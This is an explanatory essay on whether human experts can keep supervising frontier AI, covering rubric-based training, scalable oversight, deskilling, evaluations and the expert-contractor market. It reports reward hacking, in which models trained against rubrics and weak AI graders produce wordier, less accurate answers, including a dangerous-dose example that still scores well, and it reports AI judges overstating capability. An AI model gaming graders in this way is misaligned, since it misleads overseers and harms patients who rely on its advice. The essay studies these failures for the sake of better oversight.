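# Will there still be experts able to supervise frontier AI on hard tasks?

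## What supervising an AI model asks of people, and how people become able to do it

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from enormous quantities of text. This first stage of training enables a model to continue almost any document, but doesn't make it good at answering questions. In a second stage, called post-training, companies reward good answers and discourage bad ones, which requires a person or an automated system to judge the answers. People continue to check models' work after release, as when a programmer reads code that a model wrote or a radiologist looks again at a scan that a model flagged.

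Almost anyone can supervise a model on easy tasks. Hard tasks require an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or research mathematician. These experts train for many years, largely by doing routine parts of the job under someone senior. Frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) can now do a good deal of that routine work, so the future supply of supervisors depends partly on how the models change these professions.

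The supervising workforce is already large. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That count includes everyone with access, not only expert annotators, who are people with professional or advanced academic training whom a company pays to produce or judge such material. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models, the company has workers from outside data platforms choose between answers, evaluate safety, and do adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave.

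### The points at which people supervise a model

A demonstration is a worked example of a task done well. For example, a tax lawyer writes the memo that a client ought to receive, and the model learns to imitate it, including any errors. A comparison takes less work. The person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. For a rubric, the expert writes weighted criteria for a good answer in advance, and a person or another model scores answers against them.

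People use the same kinds of judgement in evaluations, which measure a model instead of changing it. One example is GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and graded the results blind.

People also review the work of AI systems in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its output or its use creates a risk. In one of its examples, a tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on a single patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer checks whether the tool is getting worse over time. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations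 that use high-risk systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out, the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

At each of these points the person has to tell a good result from one that only looks good. Models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a brief that misstates a precedent reads as smoothly as one that states it correctly. Training on raters' comparisons makes the problem worse, because if raters prefer confident wrong answers, the model learns to produce more of them. Agreement among several raters is weak protection. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgmentBench* that raters can agree because they all respond to the same surface cues.

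### Checking compared with doing

A supervisor does not always need to be able to do the task. Take the number 8,051. Finding the two primes that divide it means trying one candidate after another, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A program is similar if a complete test exists for it, one that covers every case that matters, since nobody then has to read the code. So is a mathematical proof in a language that a proof assistant such as Lean can check. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds a humbler case, the web address that a model offers as a source, which a reader can verify with a click. (The click shows that the page exists. Whether the page supports the claim takes some reading.)

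Checking an answer can also be as hard as producing it, or harder. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives an example of each. The sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long to check as to work out, while a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli takes a second to propose and would take years to test. An answer key or a thorough set of tests makes every later check easy, but someone competent has to write it first.

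When doctors make a diagnosis, they have no answer key to check it against at the time. HealthBench is a test in which a model grades medical answers against written criteria, and it includes a separate set of doctors' verdicts on whether answers met those criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 29,511 cases, typically with two doctors per case, and found disagreement on 22.5% of the cases. Doctors agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones, but this is partly because the same verdicts define both quality and disagreement. Missing context in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that better-written cases would help, but missing context accounted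 for only about 3% of the variation, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

Whether a lawyer wins is a poor guide to the quality of the work, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts, as Yang and colleagues observe, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. To test other ways of judging quality, they had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to assess them. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, their rankings closely matched the intended order (an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). When they scored answers against rubrics, the correlation was 0.15. Prompting a single model to write better or worse is an artificial way to vary quality, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other work. Still, the result fits the idea that experienced lawyers recognise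 things in a good memo that nobody managed to write down beforehand.

The same divide applies to training. In much of mathematics and coding, a program can determine whether an answer is right, and a company can train on that signal without an expert judging each answer. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of whatever does the scoring. Demand for experts is therefore likely to concentrate in work where their own judgement is hardest to check.

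Scalable oversight is the research field that studies how people can supervise AI on work they could not judge well, or quickly enough, without help. The term also covers the methods for doing this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition from 2016, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), is about how to use a limited amount of human oversight well. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the aim with medical advice, where people with no clinical training would try to get a model to give only appropriate advice without ever asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. In debate, one proposed method, AI systems argue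 for and against an answer and a human judge weighs the arguments. Other methods use models to criticise answers or to score each step of the reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank these methods for AI agents at work, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

### How people become experts

Most supervision of hard work therefore still depends on experts, and professions produce experts slowly. Trainees learn theory and vocabulary through study, then turn them into skill through junior work. A trainee radiologist, for example, drafts reports that a senior colleague corrects, and learns over many cases what they missed or misread. Later, the trainee makes real decisions with someone senior available to help. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* similarly describes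 clinical competence as something doctors build through repeated problem-solving and corrective feedback.

The repetition matters because expertise transfers poorly between cases. Research on clinical reasoning, which Borgohain and Mariathas summarise, has found that a doctor's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. A trainee who has seen few cases therefore has gaps that lectures cannot fill. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) calls the resulting worry the seed-corn problem. If AI makes senior engineers much more productive and a firm sidelines its juniors, those juniors may not get the experience they need to become its next senior engineers.

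The expertise a supervisor needs depends on the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people directed the company's coding agent, with Claude rating each user's command of the task. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33%, so a working grasp of the task was enough for most of the benefit. But "verified" meant signs such as passing tests, committed code or the user's own confirmation. These checks take little effort, and the study doesn't show whether an intermediate user would notice an error that the tests missed.

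### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation undermines the people who supervise it, and it concerns process plants and flight decks. It begins with the jobs that remain after a designer has automated everything else. The operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but automation removes the practice that maintains that skill. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments. Without practice that timing gets worse, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a period monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge of how the plant behaves also suffers, because people recall best what they use often and because, on Bainbridge's account, such knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Yet operators have to step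 in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. In 1983 the problem was partly hidden because former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants. Later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

Watching is difficult too, partly because nobody can keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. The company also installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator. If it decides faster, and on more factors, than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

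The remedies in the paper are for operators to use the manual controls for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, to practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

The point about practice applies to supervising AI models better than the rest does, because a lawyer who only grades a model's memos no longer writes them. But the lawyer has hours to respond, while a pilot has seconds, and sees errors regularly instead of waiting for a rare alarm as a plant operator does. Whether grading is itself enough practice depends on what people learn from it, and Gan and Gan treat substitutes for routine work, including simulations, the same way.

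Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this from never-skilling, in which the skill fails to form because AI did the work that would have taught it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It affects experts as well as beginners, so a reviewer can have every skill the job needs and still defer to the tool. Gan and Gan cite research in which neither training nor instructions prevented it. Gan and Gan also define verification capacity as people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without their usual automated checker.

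### Three ways in which supervision by experts can fail

There may be too few experts, the experts may have lost skill, or the model may have passed them.

There can be too few experts for the work if the profession shrinks. Never-skilling shrinks it, because a trainee who never forms the skill never becomes an expert. There can also be too few if the work grows faster than the profession. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output alone threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything an expert couldn't understand.

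A loss of skill can weaken supervision even if the number of people stays the same. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the possibility that an AI company might employ fewer researchers from the possibility that those who stay might lose the hands-on knowledge of the systems that they need to spot errors.

Models can overtake experts quickly. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%. Within roughly a year models had overtaken the specialists, and Margondai and colleagues find that such crossings have repeatedly taken one to two years. An expert who scores lower than a model can still catch some of its errors, as long as the two make different mistakes. Supervision requires the ability to recognise the errors the model still makes. Experts may keep that ability after models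 pass them in average score, or lose it sooner if the errors are subtle enough.

Suppose a hospital has six radiologists to check the tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, but needs ten. It can recruit four more, but somebody has to train them first. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees should perhaps go without AI tools until they have basic competence.

Suppose instead that all ten are at work, but when the tool is switched off, they miss bleeds they would have caught five years ago. Recruiting from other hospitals that rely on the same tool may just bring in people with the same weakness. Regular sessions of reading scans without the tool are more likely to help.

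Or suppose that the ten radiologists are as skilled as ever, but later scans keep showing that the tool was right when all ten overruled it. Hiring more radiologists or giving them more practice would not solve this problem. The hospital needs a check that does not depend on a radiologist's judgment, such as a record of what happened to the patients, or a method of scalable oversight. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops such a method for tasks beyond any single expert, in which specialists who cannot give the right answer help by ruling out wrong ones.

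A hospital's staff list doesn't show whether its ten radiologists have lost skill or are as skilled as ever but less accurate than the AI tool. To find out, the hospital would have to test them without the tool, score their answers against what the patients turned out to have, and compare the scores with the same radiologists' earlier ones.

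## How expert judgement becomes a training signal or a test

Before a company can train a model on an expert's judgement, the expert has to put it in a form a computer can apply thousands of times. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, follows Katya (not her real name), a writer who did this work after losing her content marketing job to ChatGPT. She applied to Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, and an AI system interviewed her on camera. A few weeks later she signed a contract and joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working.

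Katya and her fellow workers wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training. Others on such projects score a chatbot's answers against the lists, or write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer as if the chatbot were thinking to itself.

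Katya's ideal answers were demonstrations, and her lists were rubrics. Early chatbots relied mostly on demonstrations and ratings. Thousands of workers wrote example replies for a helpful assistant and scored the replies ChatGPT produced. The resulting models sounded clever but were often too unreliable for real work. One cause, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is that a reward model trained on people's comparisons tends to pick up superficial features of the preferred answers, such as length and formatting.

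A rubric lists the features that matter. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model to imitate expert answers to medical questions, and it scored 20.4% on a held-out part of HealthBench. It scored 34.8% when they trained it with rubrics that doctors had written.

### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI model what to take for a headache. A doctor writes four criteria for a good answer and weights them as Gunjal and colleagues do, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. A second model, the grading model, marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

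| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin because of the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | met | met |
| Explains when a headache needs emergency care | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Suggests paracetamol | 0.7 | met | met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | met | met |
| Score | 3.0 in all | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 | 3.0 / 3.0 = 1.00 |

The score becomes the reward. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, the grading model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Doctors could not do this grading by hand, because one pass through the study's roughly 20,000 medical questions produces 320,000 answers, which need 2.2 to 6.4 million marks at 7 to 20 criteria per question. An AI grader is cheap by comparison. In *Autorubric* (2026), grading for 50 training steps cost about $12, on questions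 with an average of about seven expert-written criteria.

The weights matter less than they might seem to, since Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the grading model the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. They found fixed weights brittle, although a weighted sum makes it easier to see why an answer got its score.

### What happens when a criterion is missing

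Suppose answer B also tells the patient to take eight grams of paracetamol a day, which is twice the usual adult limit and can damage the liver. The doctor didn't think to include a criterion about dose, so B still scores 1.00 and training pushes the model towards answers like it.

Adding the criterion afterwards may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues give a weight of 0.9 to avoiding a known pitfall, so adding "avoids an unsafe dose" to the list raises the total weight to 3.9. Answer A then scores 2.9 / 3.9, or 0.74. Answer B, the dangerous one, still scores higher, at 3.0 / 3.9, or 0.77, because it gets full marks on every other criterion. *V-Rubrics* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the rest of the answer, so B would score zero.

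Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in actual training. They trained a small model on medical questions, using a fairly accurate grading model, and then had three frontier models compare its answers with those it gave before training. With the rubric, the judges favoured the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they favoured the earlier answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

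About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided undesirable content. A doctor can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than all the ways an answer might mislead. The judges in this experiment were AI models, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

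Experts also leave things out because they have never had a reason to write them down. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that doctors record their diagnoses but not the hypotheses they rejected, and that programmers document finished code but not how they debugged it.

### When the grading model is wrong

Even with a good rubric, the accuracy of the grades depends on the model that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several grading models with the majority verdict of their three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that developers often use for grading, wrongly gave credit on about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, did so on about 5% of each.

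Training magnifies such errors, because the model learns to produce whatever earns credit. In medicine, the researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. When the weak grader was used in training, all three frontier models rejected 39% of these credits early on and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weak grader improved for a while and then lost a quarter of its gains.

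Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that raised the right topic without making the right claim. In the warfarin example, a grader might accept an answer that warns against ibuprofen without mentioning bleeding.

### AI feedback and what people still decide

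AI models took over some human labelling before rubrics became common. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, people wrote a short list of principles about harmful behaviour. A model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles. It then judged which of two answers followed them better, and these judgements replaced human comparisons in training the model to be harmless, though not in training it to be helpful. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to this method. Constitutional AI applied the same principles to every question, whereas a rubric is usually written for one question.

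AI models now write many of the rubrics too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models propose criteria and another step merges them into one list. Gunjal and colleagues compared AI-written rubrics with doctors' rubrics on the same HealthBench questions. Training on the AI-written rubrics gave a score of 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from training on the doctors' rubrics. But the AI had a reference answer when it wrote those rubrics. When it wrote rubrics without one, the score fell to 32.0%.

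A company can spare doctors from writing the grading criteria, but the results suffer somewhat if it has no good answer to start from. People also choose the questions and decide how much a safety error should count against an otherwise complete answer. They still do some of the scoring, too. Fortune (2026) describes contractors who use detailed rubrics to grade AI-written financial memos and legal briefs.

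### Automatic checks and training environments

Programming and mathematics need less of this labour. Gunjal and colleagues show that a reward a program can check is a rubric with one criterion. The reward is 1 if the code passes its tests or the final number matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise.

No such test exists for a good financial analysis or a good advertisement. According to Dzieza's report, AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their fields looks like. Code can still check some criteria in these fields. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* separates criteria that code can check against a known value from those that need an AI judge. In a financial memo, for instance, code could confirm the net present value, but an AI judge would have to assess whether the memo deals with the client's main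 risk.

For longer tasks, experts build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software systems where a model practises and is scored automatically. Mercor calls one version of this "world-building". A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers gets its own email accounts, calendars and chat application, and role-plays a real team until it has produced a hundred or more documents. One team invented a mining company considering a move into data centres. A worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on the documents for several days. A second team then used the material to devise tasks that a model working in the imaginary company would fail, and wrote rubrics and ideal answers for them. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, who has an interest in the outcome, predicts in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that knowledge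 workers will increasingly build such environments instead of doing repetitive analysis.

Developers sometimes ask only for tasks that the current model fails, because a model learns little from tasks on which it already gets full marks. Such tasks are getting harder to find. In The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a linguistics expert said he could think of three or four a week for OpenAI's o3 model, but only one or two for GPT-5, which came out in 2025. This is one person's experience in one field, but nothing in it suggests that his skill had declined. He had less to teach the model because it had improved.

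### Tests made from expert work

Experts build evaluations from much the same materials as training signals, and the main choice is again between a rubric and a direct comparison. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three tests of professional work: GDPval, Mercor's APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. The table below adds HealthBench.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Average time for a professional | Grading |
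|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare AI and human work |
| HealthBench | 5,000 medical conversations | not applicable | A model applies doctors' criteria |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | A model applies experts' criteria |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | People compare AI and human work |

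*GDPval* (2025) reports that experts took more than an hour on average for each comparison on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly. With two experts per task, grading one model on all 220 would take more than 440 hours. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* called the cost of recruiting experts to write and grade such tasks prohibitive for almost anyone but OpenAI.

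OpenAI therefore trained an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves. The grader nearly matches a second expert, but experts disagree often enough that this is a modest standard. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that each of the three frontier models they tested agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders agree with one another. Average agreement also doesn't show whether a grader's mistakes cancel out or all favour the same side.

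Rubric scores also need careful reading because they give partial credit, and a report can meet most of its criteria and still be unusable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models on regular work at their own research organisation. The best models scored 65% on average, which does not mean they finished 65% of the tasks.

Rubrics and head-to-head comparisons can rank models differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports both kinds of result for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 61.5% on the rubric and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61.2%. But Opus 5.5 leads by 131 points on the Elo scale, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, and that lead normally means winning about two comparisons in three.

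Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage in 29 selected evaluations. Mercor, which sells evaluations, acknowledges that using so few makes coverage look lower than it is. The map also shows uneven coverage within professions, with many tests of lawyers' tasks but almost none of legal secretaries' or court clerks'.

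### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole freelance project to a standard that a client would accept. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who supplied most of the work. The researchers collected 550 projects and kept 240, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished human work. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features.

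The researchers first tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to an overall judgement. Three evaluators, drawn from trained workers and subject experts, each compare the AI's work with the human's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The majority decides. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, a tiny fraction of the time the work took. Judging is this quick partly because the evaluators have a professional's finished work to compare against.

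In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. The original limits were $30 per task, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and one hour, according to Brand and Burnham. By mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised their work before they submitted it. Better models clearly mattered too, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same round of testing, though with a larger budget.

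As the agents improved, the Center for AI Safety tried to automate the judging. It built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' figure of 3.3%. Then they applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
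|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90, but it made the new ones look two to three times as capable as they were. For example, when a brief asked for a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge had to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents were still poor at operating that kind of software.

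A judge calibrated on one generation of models may therefore be wrong about the next, and the only way to find out is to have people grade some of the new work.

The evaluators' task is also getting harder. In the original study they agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work they saw was bad, and two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. When the evaluators instead had to say which of two AI submissions was better, or call it a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects gives them many more close calls. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

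## Mercor and the market for expert contractors

AI companies buy much of this expert work from suppliers, which recruit the people, check their credentials and run the projects. Three 19-year-olds started Mercor, the supplier that hired Katya, in 2023 to match software developers abroad with American start-ups. According to Contrary Research, the first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30%. To handle more applicants, the founders built an AI interviewer like the one Katya spoke to on camera. AI companies then began asking Mercor to find professionals to produce training data, and so many asked that the company switched to this business.

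### From cheap labels to professional judgement

The older suppliers mostly sold large volumes of data. Scale AI, founded in 2016, built the industry's largest labelling platform, where a typical job was to outline the cars in a photograph, which requires no degree. Surge AI, founded in 2020, built a set of 8,500 school-level maths problems for OpenAI, as AI Engineer notes. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising for condensed-matter physicists. AI companies increasingly needed people who could tell whether an answer was correct, while raters without specialist knowledge could judge only how well it read.

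The older kind of work continues alongside the new. Dzieza's report, as translated by 凤凰网, describes Ernest, who tutored online until his employer replaced him with a chatbot. He now plays one-minute recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marks to the millisecond when each speaker starts and stops.

Mercor's main competitors are similar in size. Surge had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Moreau's *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026), and its founder estimated that it worked with more than a million contractors. Scale took in about $870 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research. Handshake, a job site for students, moved into AI training in 2025. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) puts the new business's revenue at about $1 billion a year, nearly five times the job site's.

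### What Mercor takes in and pays out

The Information saw financial documents showing that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models. Gross revenue includes the roughly two thirds that Mercor passes on to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Handshake pays out a similar share, 60 to 70%.

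The business was still speeding up. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and Sacra estimates that the rate had reached $3 billion by the end of October. (These annualised figures project a recent month over a full year. They show how fast money is coming in, and nobody has yet received that much.)

In November 2026 Mercor announced a $750 million funding round that valued it at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Some of the money bought shares from employees, but the company has not said how much (Riley 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). In the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train frontier models.

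### How much expertise the money buys

The five million figure probably counts everyone who has signed up with Mercor. At October's rate, contractors would receive about $2 billion a year, or $400 each if split among five million people, so they can't all be working for Mercor in any ordinary sense. Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week.

The hours can be estimated from the revenue. Two thirds of revenue was about $3.7 million a day in June and $5.5 million a day in October, so $4 million a day is a cautious estimate for the second half of the year. Divided among 30,000 people, that is $133 each per day, weekends included, or about $930 a week.

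Contrary Research gives an average rate of $85 an hour for October 2025. If the average has since risen to $95, $4 million a day buys about 42,000 hours, or roughly ten hours a week for each of 30,000 contractors. About 5,300 people working eight hours every day of the year could supply those hours, or 7,400 people with weekends off. October's revenue and the $85 rate would give about 11,000. If Mercor now has more than 30,000 people at work, each works fewer hours on average, but the total is the same.

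Handshake's figures are similar. In a job advert, Handshake (2026) said it paid about $60 million a month to over 30,000 people, an average of at most about $2,000 each. At $75 an hour, that is at most about 27 hours of work a month.

If Surge and Scale also pay out two thirds of their revenue at $85 an hour, the four companies together buy the time of about 25,000 full-time people. The estimate is crude because many Surge and Scale workers earn far less and the revenue figures come from different dates. It also includes caption writers and voice actors along with surgeons. The United States alone has more than a million lawyers and about as many doctors, so even if the estimate is several times too low, AI companies are buying a small fraction of all expert time.

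A modest decline in the number of lawyers would therefore not leave these companies short of lawyers to hire, but a similar decline could cause a shortage in a narrow speciality, which may have only a few dozen people. The total is also a poor measure of how much the experts influence a model. One doctor's rubric can score thousands of answers, so a few thousand hours of work may shape a model's medical advice, and mistakes in that work spread just as widely.

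### Why the pay is high

Training a model can pay lawyers as much as many clients do. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists rates that recruiters were advertising in October, citing Bloomberg. AI Productivity gives some earlier rates at Mercor, and Handshake has advertised for billing clerks. The title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) refers to pay well above anything in the table.

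| Work | Dollars an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney | up to 400 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist | up to 250 | AI Productivity |
| Condensed-matter physicist | 170 | PYMNTS |
| Poet | 150 | AI Productivity |
| Software engineer | up to 120 | PYMNTS |
| Billing clerk | 75 | Handshake |
| Social media marketer | 45 | AI Productivity |
| General data labeller | 16, down from 21 | AI Productivity |

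The obvious explanation for the high hourly pay is that experts are scarce. Another is that the work may end at any time, so people want more per hour to cover the gaps between jobs.

The order of pay rates in the table fits scarcity only loosely. Lawyers and dermatologists also earn more than marketers in their other work, so a buyer has to offer them more to compete. Billing clerks are a better test, because there are plenty of them and $75 an hour is well above their usual wage. That rate is easier to explain by the project being short-term than by scarcity.

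Mercor also has plenty of applicants. By February 2025 it had assessed 468,000, more than fifteen times the 30,000 people working for it later that year. It has cut pay while its revenue was growing rapidly. In late 2025 it abruptly ended a labelling project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people, and paid $16 an hour on a new project instead of $21. It said the pay was lower because the new project offered steadier work.

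Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed had seen projects demand more in less time and for less money as they went on. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. A later project was almost identical, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find questions the model failed. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, heard for five weeks that her project was about to restart. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay, describes a project that was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week but ended without notice after two weeks, when the writer had worked about 20 hours in all.

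Some of this instability starts with the clients, because a supplier with so few large customers has good reason to keep its workforce easy to dismiss. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. When Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, rival AI companies no longer wanted Scale handling their data. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI was already winding down its work with Scale that month.

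For common skills, then, insecure work explains the high pay better than scarcity does. Scarcity probably matters too for a dermatologist or a condensed-matter physicist. But most of the detailed accounts of projects being cut short come from writers and other creative workers, so we can learn little from them about how suppliers treat specialists who are hard to replace. In both cases, a high advertised rate is poor evidence that the world is running out of experts.

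The working conditions may also affect what clients receive. Mercor's contractors install Insightful, a program that records what they do on their computers and can mark time as unproductive, which may reduce their pay. Chris, a television writer, switched it off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the time limit. A retail specialist had her limit for each task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched the program off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help her write questions that would defeat a model. All the suppliers forbid this because they sell human judgement, and staff describe a constant effort to filter it out. Nobody knows how much gets through, but if it is a lot, some of what AI companies treat as an expert's independent view comes from another model.

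### Who does the work

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals who have lost their jobs, writers and artists without enough work, full-time employees earning extra in the evenings, and people with new advanced degrees who can't find a first job. India is the largest source of Mercor's contractors, followed by the United States. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants.

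Some of these contractors train AI because it took their previous work. Chris used to write episodes of an unscripted television show. At the end of 2024 the producers told him they no longer needed him, and he later learned they were drafting episodes with ChatGPT. In October 2025 he accepted an offer to write a complete science-fiction script for a large AI company. AI training became his only income, and he says award-winning producers and directors are quietly supporting their families the same way. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist whom Futurism mentions among Mercor's workers, lost his job in 2024, but the account does not attribute this to AI.

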